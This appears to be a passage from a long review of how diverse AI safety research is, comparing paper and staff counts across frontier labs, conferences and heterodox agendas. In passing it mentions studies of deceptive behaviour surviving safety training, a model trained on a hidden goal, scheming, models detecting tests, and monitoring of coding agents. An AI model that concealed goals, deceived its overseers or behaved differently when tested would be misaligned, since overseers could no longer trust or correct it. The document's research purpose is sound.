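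A fall of 0.016 is large for this measure because random pairs of papers have so little in common that their average distance is about 0.98, only 0.02 below the maximum. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the trend to the field converging on deep learning and, later, generative AI. The term "large language models" was not among the 1,000 most common in 2015 but ranked 21st in 2025. Private language models cannot have started the decline, which was well under way before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and, if anything, slowed slightly afterwards.

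This is the clearest sign of convergence in the recent data, but it has two weaknesses. It covers all of computer science, so it would appear even if AI research were as varied as ever and only its share of the discipline had grown. Some of the shared vocabulary may also have little to do with topics. Bekkerman and colleagues found that standard wording about licences, funding and conflicts of interest accounted for most of an apparent loss of diversity in the health and life sciences. They filtered out such phrases there but not in computer science, where the name of one conference, Neural Information Processing Systems, rose from 107th to 15th among the most common terms. Papers that cite the same conferences will look more alike on this measure whatever they are about.

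Khanbayov and Kurban studied only AI research, using 80,814 papers from 2017 to 2025. Papers with a keyword containing "language model" numbered fewer than 340 a year until 2022 and reached 3,720 in 2025, or 19% of that year's papers. At ACL, the main conference on language processing, the top five topics took a growing share of papers, while older specialities such as working out which words refer to the same person stagnated or shrank. Khanbayov and Kurban call this consolidation, but they also describe new subtopics forming inside the dominant ones, such as systems that look up documents before answering. Whether variety fell overall therefore depends on how finely one divides language model research, as in the invented example.

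Changes at a single conference can also reflect who still publishes there. According to *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026), the share of language researchers' papers going to ACL and its sister venues fell from about 80% in 2020 to 63% in 2025. The share going to general machine-learning venues rose from about 4% in 2015 to 31%. If researchers on some topics moved sooner than others, ACL would look narrower even though no one had changed topics.

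*How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) compares the number of papers on each topic in 2022–2024 with the number in 2019–2021. The five topics that declined most include the theory of fairness, which critics of AI companies might point to, but also the training of deep networks, which is central to what the companies do. The list therefore does not seem to be one of subjects that companies would prefer to see neglected.

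### How safety disappears in the totals

Safety research could change completely without much effect on any of these measures. Suppose it makes up 2% of AI papers and goes from twelve equally popular agendas to one. Entropy across AI would fall by 0.02 × ln 12, or about 0.05, and the effective number of topics would fall by about 5%. A modest change in the popularity of computer vision could hide that. AI as a whole could also converge on language models while research on their safety used a growing range of methods.

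Khanbayov and Kurban counted 13 papers on mechanistic interpretability in 2023 and 100 in 2025. That is a large increase for a safety agenda, but the 2025 papers were still only 0.5% of that year's total. The count also doesn't distinguish between methods, so it would stay the same if every one of those researchers switched to sparse autoencoders or abandoned them for linear probes.

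## Counts of safety papers from companies and universities

The best way to see what has happened in safety research is to count only safety papers, by topic and by author. Several groups have done this since 2024. Their samples are much smaller than those for AI as a whole, and their results depend heavily on what each group counts as safety research.

### Eighty papers from three labs

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. It includes papers that appeared on a company's website or whose first author listed the company as an affiliation. The first version missed some relevant papers because of a coding error. The corrected version, from late September 2024, includes 80 papers.

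The count covers technical work that makes large-scale accidents or misuse less likely, and excludes research on systems already in use. It therefore can't show whether the labs neglect harms to today's users.

The papers were sorted into 11 categories. Improving human feedback had 31 papers, mechanistic interpretability 19, robustness (keeping a model's behaviour acceptable on unusual or hostile inputs) 10 and safety evaluations 9. Five other categories shared the remaining 11 papers, and the last two, multi-agent safety and AI control, had none. The effective number of topics is about 5.5 out of a possible 11.

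The figure doesn't show on its own that the research is narrow, because it has no comparison group and depends on the list of categories. For example, "Enhancing human feedback" combines the standard method for making chatbots helpful with speculative schemes such as debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. Splitting it evenly into two categories would raise the effective number to 7.2.

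The zeros are also uncertain. DeepMind had published Melting Pot, a set of tests of how AI agents cooperate, but titles such as "Melting Pot 2.0" contained none of the search keywords. Delaney and colleagues say that their zero understates the labs' work on multi-agent safety.

### What a company gains from each topic

Companies don't publish everything, so Delaney and colleagues also considered what a company would gain from each kind of research. They looked at three incentives:

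- Reputation: the work may attract customers and staff, or prevent an embarrassing incident.
- Regulation: the work may help the company comply with present or future rules.
- Usefulness: the work may make the product better.

Human feedback does well on all three because it makes chatbots less offensive, less likely to produce illegal content and much more helpful. Model organisms of misalignment do badly. These are models researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the misbehaviour and test remedies. Such work could alarm the public, give regulators evidence for new rules and make a company liable for a danger it demonstrably knew about.

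| Approach | Papers | What a company stands to gain or lose | Forecast for company research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | More helpful and less offensive products | Stays large |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Attracts technical staff; could ease compliance or invite stricter rules | Stays large |
| Robustness | 10 | Opens up high-stakes uses | Stays large |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Satisfies regulators and lets the company shape the tests | Stays large |
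| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Restrictions could make AI agents less useful | Grows if models start to seek power |
| Honest AI | 3 | More reliable products | Grows, perhaps unpublished |
| Safety by design | 2 | Distant and uncertain pay-off | Stays small |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Helps with privacy law and leaks | Grows |
| Model organisms | 1 | Bad publicity and legal liability | Stays small |
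| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Nobody clearly gets the blame for failures | Stays small |
| AI control | 0 | No strong incentive either way | Grows if outsiders show that it works |

Companies have incentives to work on evaluations, but a company that designs its own tests may make them easy to pass, and an outside tester may do the same to win more contracts. Delaney and colleagues therefore recommend that governments and donors support evaluations regardless of how much companies spend on them.

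Delaney and colleagues did not analyze the values of staff and founders, although these may explain some of the pattern. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers (12 of 17, a count that seems to predate the corrected total of 19). Delaney and colleagues suggest that this could reflect the company's own history rather than corporate incentives, which fits Hendrycks's view that Anthropic's leadership drove the surge in interpretability.

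This analysis doesn't depend on unequal access to models. The labs can study their own models as deeply as they like, so a lack of access can't explain why their papers cluster on a few topics.

### How the forecasts have held up

The forecast about model organisms has proved the least accurate. The 2024 count included only one paper on the subject, Anthropic's demonstration that deceptive behaviour trained into a model can survive later safety training. In March 2025 Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, in which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and challenged four teams to find it, and three succeeded. In June 2025 OpenAI published *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, in which researchers trained models on bad advice in narrow subjects and studied why the models then misbehaved more generally.

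Google DeepMind has moved in the same direction. According to the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI companies, DeepMind's interpretability team changed its strategy in December 2025. The team said one reason was that researchers had become better at deliberately training safety-relevant behaviour into models.

Delaney and colleagues thought Anthropic might continue working on model organisms, because its researchers pioneered them, but expected the approach to remain unattractive to companies in general. A few examples are enough to show that the expected legal risk and reputational damage did not stop the work, and that a forecast based only on corporate incentives can fail within a year. They are too few to establish what share of the labs' output now involves model organisms.

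The forecast about control seems to have held up better. In 2024 Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper explicitly framed as control research, by Greenblatt and others at the nonprofit Redwood Research. The Future of Life Institute reports that by mid-2026 OpenAI was monitoring its internal coding agents with a system that reads their reasoning and actions and raises an alert if they seem to depart from the user's intent. In this case a nonprofit developed an agenda and a frontier lab took up something close to it, which is the reverse of the direction critics describe.

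Safety by design, which includes guaranteed-safe AI and agent foundations, seems to have remained a small part of the companies' research. The Future of Life Institute found no public plans that put numerical bounds on the risk of losing control of a model at any of the nine companies it graded. This is only indirect evidence, since a company could fund the research without such a plan.

### More papers from universities, more citations for companies

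To compare companies with universities, Strauss and colleagues gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers had authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They classed 1,178 of the papers as safety and reliability research.

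Many papers have authors from several institutions, so credit for each paper was divided among them. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half of the paper and half of its citations. By this method, the universities wrote 438 safety papers and the companies wrote 255. Safety papers were a slightly larger share of the companies' generative AI papers, about a sixth compared with an eighth for the universities.

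Companies rank ahead of universities by citations, the reverse of their order by number of papers. Companies wrote 30% of all generative AI papers, including those not about safety, but received 60% of the citations. Company papers averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for university papers. In safety research alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities.

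A few famous papers have a large effect on these means. Strauss and colleagues note that their data omits the citations of OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000. Adding them would raise the companies' mean from 78 to 87, and OpenAI's from 278 to about 480. Companies also differ greatly. Microsoft's mean was 32, barely above the University of Washington's 30, so not every company has the advantage.

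Choice of topic doesn't explain the gap either. After adjusting for topic, Strauss and colleagues still found that a company paper had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most cited 1%. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that papers funded by large technology companies are cited more and are also more insular.

The companies' safety papers were mostly about alignment and testing and evaluation. Strauss and colleagues interpret this as a preference for studying models before release. They used two language models to classify the testing and evaluation papers, and only 15% to 35% dealt substantively with systems in use. However, the proportion was similar for companies and universities.

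### Bias and high-risk uses

The contrast is sharper for research on ethics and bias, such as unjustified differences in how a model treats people of different races or incomes. Strauss and colleagues say only academics now give it attention. That may be a little too strong, because their charts omit the number of papers when an institution had fewer than ten in a category. Anthropic had only 62 papers in total, so it could have written several on bias without the charts showing a number for them.

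Their classification may also hide some company work. Each paper could belong to only one category, and they observe that companies increasingly treat bias as part of a model's personality or values, so a paper on bias written from that angle could easily end up under alignment. Some well-cited company papers on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, were also classified as alignment, although the behaviour matters most in products.

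Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for keywords related to high-risk uses. About 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers touched on at least one of eight areas. The breakdown below gives the number of papers, adjusted for authorship, and their share of each group's generative AI research.

| Area | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
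| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) |
| Persuasion, addiction and sycophancy | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) |
| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |

Universities' lead comes entirely from medicine and misinformation. Without those topics, companies would be slightly ahead, at about 3.5% to 3.2%. Universities work with hospitals, so they would probably write more medical papers whatever the companies' motives. On accuracy, where improving a product largely also makes it safer, the companies' share was twice the universities'.

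The search also found many papers that have little to do with safety. Strauss and colleagues classed only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers as safety research. The 4% and 6% figures therefore measure how often generative AI papers mention certain subjects, not how much safety work either group does on them.

By these counts, companies and universities both neglect high-risk uses. Strauss and colleagues blame the companies' commercial incentives and control over usage data. They also blame an "x-risk" ideology, meaning a preoccupation with remote catastrophes, which they say spread from corporate labs to universities.

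They work on the AI Disclosures Project, and their paper argues for giving outsiders access to data from deployed systems. That position doesn't make their counts wrong, but it influenced which subjects they called high-risk and therefore what they counted as a gap. Delaney and colleagues, whose main concern was large-scale risk, excluded most of those subjects from the start. Readers would therefore get a different idea of what the labs neglect depending on which study they read.

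### Who and what the counts miss

The six universities are all American, and the sample has no separate group for nonprofits or government institutes. So it can't show how companies compare with researchers in Montreal, Oxford or Beijing, or with an organisation like Redwood Research.

The data on the companies is uneven as well. Strauss and colleagues used OpenAlex, a public database of research, which had no papers from Anthropic. They added research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, including some blog posts, but didn't do the same for Meta. Despite its large research division, Meta had 64 papers in the data, the same number as OpenAI.

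Language models did much of the sorting, and they make mistakes. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) had one language model judge whether safety or ethics was an important aim of each candidate paper, and a second model repeat the task on a sample. The two agreed on 85% of papers, but they would often have agreed by chance because most papers were judged to have such an aim. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.46, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The models agreed much better on simpler questions, such as whether a paper mentioned harm to people.

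Unpublished research is a bigger problem, because companies have more reason to publish some topics than others. Delaney and colleagues note that interpretability is relatively harmless to publish, while research on robustness can help attackers and research on honesty can help competitors. Interpretability may therefore make up a smaller share of the companies' safety research than of their published safety papers.

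Changes in what companies choose to publish can also affect these counts. Strauss and colleagues found that the number of generative AI papers fell at several institutions between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and cited press reports that it was holding back research for competitive reasons. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) finds that the share of papers with a company author at five AI conferences has fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021. If companies hold back commercially valuable work first, safety papers will make up a growing share of what they publish, even without an increase in safety research.

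Where a company publishes can also distort a count. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke used a language model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers. The share about safety rose slightly at OpenAI and DeepMind up to 2025, and fell clearly at Anthropic. A reader pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment site, which Finke had not included. Some or all of Anthropic's decline may therefore be an artefact of that omission.

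### Conference counts from 2026

Two counts from 2026 cover far more papers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) classifies 55,794 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences and finds 2,328 on safety. The number of safety papers grew from 9 in 2019 (0.3% of accepted papers) to 999 in 2026 (8.3%), not counting one of the three conferences, which was still to come that year. Silva and Oduro examined 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025 at ten conferences, three of them devoted to ethics and society, and found 2,182 on safety.

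Companies led little of this work. In the three-conference count, MATS, a fellowship programme for new safety researchers, led the most safety papers (48), followed by the Montreal institute Mila (46) and Google DeepMind (42). The counting method favoured Mila over companies. If papers with at least one affiliated author are counted instead, DeepMind has 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. Together these make up at most about a tenth of the total, although the count probably missed some affiliations.

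Most of the recent growth in safety papers has come from people with no detectable link to the established safety organisations and funders. Those organisations and funders were linked to 5 of the 9 papers in 2019, but only 150 of the 954 that the study could check in 2026. Frontier labs write only a small part of the field's conference papers, so if they are directing the field, they must be doing it through influence.

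The table below roughly compares the topics with those in the labs' own papers. Its first row combines alignment training with scalable oversight, as Delaney and colleagues do, and its third combines adversarial robustness with red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

| Topic | Three labs, 2022 to mid-2024 | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
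|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training and oversight | 39% | 27% | 23% |
| Interpretability | 24% | 28% | 35% |
| Robustness and red-teaming | 13% | 25% | 25% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| Model organisms | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| AI control | 0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The same three themes make up at least 75% of the papers in every column. This supports the critics' claim about direction, since the wider field concentrates on subjects the labs also favour. But interpretability makes up a larger share of conference papers than of the labs' papers, and human feedback, the labs' biggest topic, makes up a smaller share.

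The effective number of topics is 8.0 out of 17 for the three conferences and 6.9 out of 19 for the ten. Neither figure is directly comparable to the labs' 5.5, because the topic lists differ and a sample of 80 papers misses rare topics. Drawing 80 papers at random from the three-conference set would give about 7 on average, which narrows the gap with the labs.

The counts also show little sign of a steady loss of variety. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic at the three conferences from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Research on dangerous capabilities, scheming and monitoring grew from almost nothing. These are frontier-lab concerns, so their growth fits the claim about the direction of research, but it also increased the number of active topics.

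Model organisms and control remain almost absent from conference papers, even though the labs have taken them up. Conferences are a poor place to look for this work because much safety research appears only as preprints, reports and blog posts. Delaney and colleagues' forecast about model organisms would have looked correct if checked against conference papers alone.

Silva and Oduro, whose counts extend beyond companies, found that ethics papers, including work on bias, rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025 and kept a share of between 5% and 7%. Safety research grew faster and overtook ethics in 2025. The two fields are separate partly by definition, since Silva and Oduro normally classed social bias as ethics, but their researchers also tend to work apart. In *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) found that over 80% of collaborations across 6,442 papers stayed within either safety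 or ethics.

Only 0.8% of the safety papers Silva and Oduro counted used evidence from deployed systems, compared with 4.8% of ethics papers. Only 1.1% studied people, compared with 10.5% of ethics papers. Nearly 94% of the safety papers relied on automated measurements. They don't separate company papers from university papers, but academics must have written most of these studies too, because the labs' share of conference papers is small.

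## How varied safety research is outside the labs

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) includes the preprints and forum posts that conference counts miss, so it is a better source for finding unconventional technical agendas. Most of the unconventional agendas it lists have very few people working on them.

### How the Shallow review works

The review covers the year to 30 November 2025. Its compilers collected every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, everything by about 120 safety researchers, and all posts on the Alignment Forum, where much of the field publishes informally. These and other searches produced more than 3,000 links. A language model first sorted them, then people checked the results and assigned those that remained to about 70 agendas. According to the review's *Methodology*, work can be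 grouped into an agenda by similar methods, similar aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators".

The 2025 edition has about 800 links, compared with about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023, but this is weak evidence of growing variety. Arb Research estimates that the field grows by around 20% a year. At that rate, 300 links would have become 360. Most of the other 440 presumably come from a more thorough search, as the compilers say they "looked harder".

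The review leaves out misuse, policy, security and general tests of capability, so it covers little critical work on companies' products. It also relies on public papers and posts, and the compilers admit that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems". It therefore misses early ideas that nobody can yet write a paper about, which are probably more common in heterodox agendas than in established ones.

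The compilers spent only about two hours on each entry, and some errors got through. A reader from AE Studio, a company that looks for neglected approaches to alignment, pointed out that all three titles listed for its agenda were invented, although the links led to real work with different titles.

The counts are still useful despite those limits. *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)* lists 202 papers and posts under 14 headings. Sparse coding, which includes work on sparse autoencoders, has 44, and reverse engineering has 33. The effective number of headings is about 11, so the work is spread fairly evenly. The page on evaluations, *Evals* (2025), lists 183 items under 12 headings. Red-teaming has 57, and the effective number of headings is about 8.

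These are counts of listings, and one paper can appear under several headings. In the red-teaming list, an auditing tool called Petri and a study of AI agents as insider threats each appear twice.

### Papers and people

A list of agendas overstates variety if most researchers work on a few of them. Arb Research roughly estimates the staff for most headings, usually as a range of full-time posts. The table shows the total range for each part of the review, counting "100+" as 100.

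| Part of the review | Papers and posts | Estimated staff |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment (mostly post-training) | 18 | over 500 |
| Other work on model behaviour, including control | 204 | 310–920 |
| Interpretability | 202 | 380–930 |
| Evaluations | 183 | 360–690 |
| Using AI to align AI | 25 | 20–80 |
| Theory, including agent foundations | 65 | 15–75 |
| Safety by construction, including guaranteed-safe AI | 13 | 10–115 |
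| Multi-agent work | 62 | 40–65 |

The last three rows contain most of the heterodox technical agendas. They account for 18% of the papers but only about 4% of the staff if every range is at its low end, and 7.5% if every range is at its high end. Iterative alignment has the opposite imbalance, with over 500 staff and 18 papers. Counting papers therefore makes the field look more balanced than counting staff does.

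The list contains 64 agendas, counting iterative alignment once. Taking the midpoint of each range in the same estimates gives an effective number of about 33, so the field is about half as varied as the list suggests but still far from a monoculture. However, 26 of the 64 agendas are subdivisions of interpretability and evaluations, and counting those as two agendas would give a much lower effective number.

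Whether iterative alignment belongs in the comparison is debatable, since many of its staff spend their time making products usable. Excluding it only raises the heterodox share from 6% to 8%, using the midpoints of the ranges. The bigger problems are that some of the ranges are extremely wide and that one person can count towards several agendas.

The share is small and divided among many projects. The 17 heterodox headings with an estimate have about nine people each, using the midpoints. In the earlier invented example, ten researchers in a hundred did a lot of good, but they all worked on one alternative. If 17 alternatives share six people in every hundred, any that needs a critical mass will probably never reach it.

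Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which seeks a mathematical theory of intelligent agents and what it means for them to be aligned, has three staff and six listed outputs. Ten times as many staff might not make the mathematics go ten times faster. Having only nine people is a more serious limit for an agenda that has to build software or train models.

### What happened to four heterodox agendas

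Headcounts at one date can't show whether an agenda is growing or shrinking, but the outputs, names and funders that Arb Research lists give some idea for four agendas. The table treats Scientist AI separately from guaranteed-safe AI, although the two overlap. Of the multi-agent headings, it covers only the two that deal with interactions among AI systems.

| Agenda | Papers and posts | Staff | Named funders |
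|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 10 | No estimate | None |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | 5 | 10–100 | ARIA, Coefficient Giving, Survival and Flourishing Fund, Manifund, Mila/CIFAR |
| Scientist AI | 2 | 1–10 | ARIA, Gates Foundation, Future of Life Institute, Coefficient Giving, Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences |
| Developmental interpretability | 14 | 10–50 | Manifund, Survival and Flourishing Fund, EA Funds |
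| Multi-agent safety | 24 | 20–25 | Survival and Flourishing Fund, Cooperative AI Foundation, Google DeepMind, Macroscopic Ventures, Coefficient Giving |

**Agent foundations**, the tradition of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has lost its central place. Its researchers hope to prove which kinds of aligned system are impossible and which conditions any aligned system must meet, and eventually to design one that stays safe when it reflects on and changes itself. The names listed for 2025 are mostly individuals, and one of the ten outputs is a retrospective on a small fellowship called Dovetail. The work has changed little and still consists of proofs and essays, such as an analysis by Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter of how idealised models of intelligence fail when the agent is part of the world it reasons about.

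None of this requires access to a model, so closed weights can't have held it back directly. They could have done so indirectly if newcomers think work without frontier models is irrelevant, as Krueger suggested. But the rise of language models would have drawn people towards experiments even if every weight had been public.

The theorists have also been converging with one another. Abram Demski, one of the best known, describes a decade in which research partners drifted apart, then a spring when he and his colleagues seemed to have "arrived at a shared space". Agreement among a handful of people after years of separate work is closer to Zollman's transient diversity than to what the critics describe.

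**Guaranteed-safe AI** is publicly funded and has moved towards practical software. Researchers write a formal model of the world and a formal specification of what counts as safe, then have an AI system produce a plan or program with a quantitative guarantee that it meets the specification. In one version, a gatekeeper sits between users and a powerful AI and allows only actions that pass the check. This avoids having to work out what information the AI holds but does not report, but someone has to define concepts such as harm precisely enough for a proof, and the guarantee is only as reliable as the world model.

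Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs a programme on this approach. The programme's thesis document, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), says an ARIA programme should pursue something "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention". That criterion favours neglected work by design and puts the programme director in the position of Kitcher's laboratory director.

The 2025 outputs are more modest than the original ambition. They include a benchmark for AI-written programs that come with proofs of correctness, tools for specifying and verifying code, and a test of the approach on language-model agents. Verified code is a sensible place to start, because it is much easier to specify what a sorting program should do than to define a safe power grid or a safe conversation. *A layman friendly summary of alignment research*, originally a note for the French administration,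 describes guaranteed-safe approaches as still in development and calls it speculative how satisfactory they will be. It also says the labs' current approaches are not satisfactory.

Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI is an attempt to get the benefits of powerful AI without building agents. The system would model the world, track its uncertainty and answer questions, but would have no goals. It could speed up science, check the actions that a riskier AI agent proposes, and perhaps help researchers build safer agents later.

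Six funders support this agenda, more than for most agendas in the review, yet Arb Research estimates that only one to ten people work on it. One of its two listed outputs is the paper in which Bengio and colleagues set out the proposal. The other is about pitfalls of AI systems that automate research, which seems to be a different subject with a similar name. By late 2025, the agenda had a prominent leader but hardly any published results. A shortage of interested funders doesn't seem to be keeping it small.

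Experts disagree about whether this research should expand. Comments on the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* (2024) quote Gleave, who found the ambitious versions unconvincing and thought the more tractable theory avoided the hard parts of the problem. A commenter asked the compilers to remove the criticism because it contained no detailed argument. The 2025 edition still lists a critique by Gleave, under guaranteed-safe AI. Gleave runs a nonprofit, so in at least one case doubts about a heterodox agenda came from outside the labs.

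**Developmental interpretability** studies how structure forms inside a model during training, whereas most interpretability research examines models that are already trained. Its main organisation, Timaeus, uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that relates how a model learns to the shape of the set of good solutions. Researchers hope to detect when a dangerous ability or a tendency to deceive starts to form, and to intervene early.

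The agenda has broadened. Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet, two of its leading researchers, also work on data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour to particular training examples. One 2025 paper combines the two subjects by examining how a training example's influence changes from one stage of training to the next. Another paper, by researchers outside Timaeus, uses crosscoders, close relatives of the popular sparse autoencoders, to study the less conventional question of how a language model learns grammar.

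This agenda is the most vulnerable of the four to restricted access because it needs checkpoints saved throughout training, which frontier labs don't normally share and most open-weight releases don't include. Researchers can develop the method on small models they train themselves and on the few language models whose developers publish everything. But if a dangerous tendency appears only during the training of the largest models, only the labs could observe it forming.

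**Multi-agent safety** shows the clearest growth. The 2025 review gave it a top-level section for the first time, with 62 papers and posts under six headings. Some of these headings are about whose values an AI system should follow, so the 24 items in the table are a better measure of work on multi-agent safety itself.

Researchers on this agenda still use traditional game theory, which works out what ideally rational agents would do, but they now also put language models into games and markets and observe how they behave. The 2025 list includes experiments on the conventions that form in groups of models, on whether models cooperate more when they can communicate, and on how models behave when they compete for an audience. Researchers can run most of these experiments through an ordinary paid interface. The agenda's growth therefore fits the idea that access influences which topics flourish,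 but cheap and capable AI agents would have made the subject more urgent anyway. The agenda is still a tiny part of the conference literature.

Restricted model access can't easily explain why agent foundations and Scientist AI are small. It better explains the limits of developmental interpretability, but that field has more papers and probably more staff than either of the other two.

The review lists very few inactive projects. The clearest example is half of FAIR, Meta's research laboratory, which suggests that unorthodox agendas are not the only ones that disappear.

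### Breadth and division in academic research

Academic research looks much broader when judged by the peer-reviewed literature. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two large databases for papers on AI or machine learning that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers by following references from 11 influential works. They screened 2,783 candidates and kept 383.

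The vocabulary of those papers falls into four clusters: human and social concerns such as trust and accountability, safe reinforcement learning, the reliability of classifiers, and adversarial attacks. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, where a system fails when its data is messy or unusual. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes classic agent foundations questions about whether an AI would accept correction or what it would do if it could rewrite its own code.

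Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety naturally extends older traditions of engineering safety, and that treating it as a campaign against human extinction shuts out people who could contribute. They too are concerned about narrowing, but they blame a way of thinking about risk, and their argument has little to do with access to models.

The breadth of the results depends partly on the search. A search that includes every paper on "robust" machine learning will find a lot of work on noisy data, most of it by people who may not think of themselves as safety researchers. This search also ended on 1 November 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, and excluded most preprints. The results are good evidence that academic safety research was varied before the current labs dominated discussion, but they can't show whether it stayed varied.

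Roytburg and Miller used more recent data to study who works with whom. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to select those on safety or ethics. About 45% matched only safety keywords, 46% only ethics keywords and 9.5% both. They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers, linking co-authors.

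In that network, 83.1% of links were between people of the same type. If authors who worked in only one of the two fields had paired up at random, about half of the links among them would have been within a field. The connections between the fields depend on few people and papers. Five percent of papers provide more than 85% of the bridges, and when Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of links between people of the same type rose to 90.7%.

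Roytburg and Miller trace the split to two arguments, neither of which depends on who can inspect the weights. Ethics researchers object that worry about remote catastrophes takes money and attention from people whom AI is already harming. Engineers complain that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague to build into a model.

The split probably has less to do with AI safety in the narrow sense than it appears. Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 of the papers with their own classification and agreed with 81.1% of the ethics labels but only 27.3% of the safety labels. They put most of the other "safety" papers under reliability or general machine learning, including some that used words like "conservative" in a purely technical sense. Much of the measured distance may therefore be between ethicists and ordinary machine-learning engineers, who would have little reason to write papers together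 anyway.

The headline figure also understates the crossover between the two fields. Just over half of the authors in the network had touched on both, either in a single paper or across several. Many researchers take an interest in the other field but seldom work with its specialists.

### Who pays for other agendas

Money from outside the labs could keep neglected agendas alive, and some of it clearly goes to work that labs have little reason to do. ARIA supports guaranteed-safe AI, Scientist AI and Kosoy's mathematical work. The UK AI Security Institute also supports Kosoy, and has its own team of an estimated five to ten people trying to prove that a safety procedure would work if it had unlimited data and computing power. Coefficient Giving funds both unorthodox agendas and ones the labs favour, including activation engineering, a form of steering that Anthropic also funds.

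Labs also fund some of the alternatives. Arb Research names funders for 11 of the 18 headings under theory, safety by construction and multi-agent work. It lists Google DeepMind or OpenAI under five of the 11, all in multi-agent work, and lists no lab as a funder of guaranteed-safe AI, Scientist AI or any of the theoretical agendas. Multi-agent safety is also the agenda that has grown most visibly. It isn't clear whether the funding came before the growth, and a lab may well fund a subject because it is already growing.

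Lists of research priorities are broader than either the labs' publications or the Shallow review. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They included staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as people from universities, government institutes and nonprofits. Societal resilience, which means preparing for failures and misuse that aren't prevented, became one of the four main areas in the 2026 edition.

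Several of its priorities are the kind of deployment-stage research that Strauss and colleagues found missing. It calls for real-world trials of how AI affects mental health, with gradual release as in medicine, and for studies of how often AI-generated abuse images harm children. It also asks for multi-agent red-teaming and for ways to monitor groups of AI agents after release. Other priorities are close to the labs' concerns, such as tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested. It has a section on verification but none on the theory of agency.

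The Singapore document is a shared list and comes with no grants. It also cautions that a lack of research is not always the problem. It judges the science of child safety comparatively mature and says the main difficulties there are setting common standards and getting companies to adopt existing methods. A wider range of research agendas would do little to help with either.

These sources don't show how much money reaches heterodox work. Arb Research doesn't collect funding amounts, and a list of funders doesn't distinguish a small grant from a national programme. Scientist AI has six named funders and at most about ten staff, while iterative alignment has 500 staff on company payrolls. Staff figures are the better guide for now, and they support the reply that the field has little variety.

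More grants could expand outside work on some agendas sooner than on others. A funder can hire theorists, pay for verification tools or buy access to commercial models for experiments with groups of agents. But it can't buy a frontier model's training checkpoints unless the developer agrees to share them.

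## How sparse autoencoders spread through interpretability

Counts of papers and staff show which topics researchers work on, but seldom how they came to work on them. The spread of sparse autoencoders is easier to trace because most steps left a dated paper, forum post or software release. The method began as an experiment on artificial data at a start-up in 2022, and by August 2024 all three frontier labs had published large projects on it.

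### One neuron, several concepts

Language models represent text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. A single number, or neuron, often responds to unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret a model in the simplest way, by working out what each neuron stands for. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

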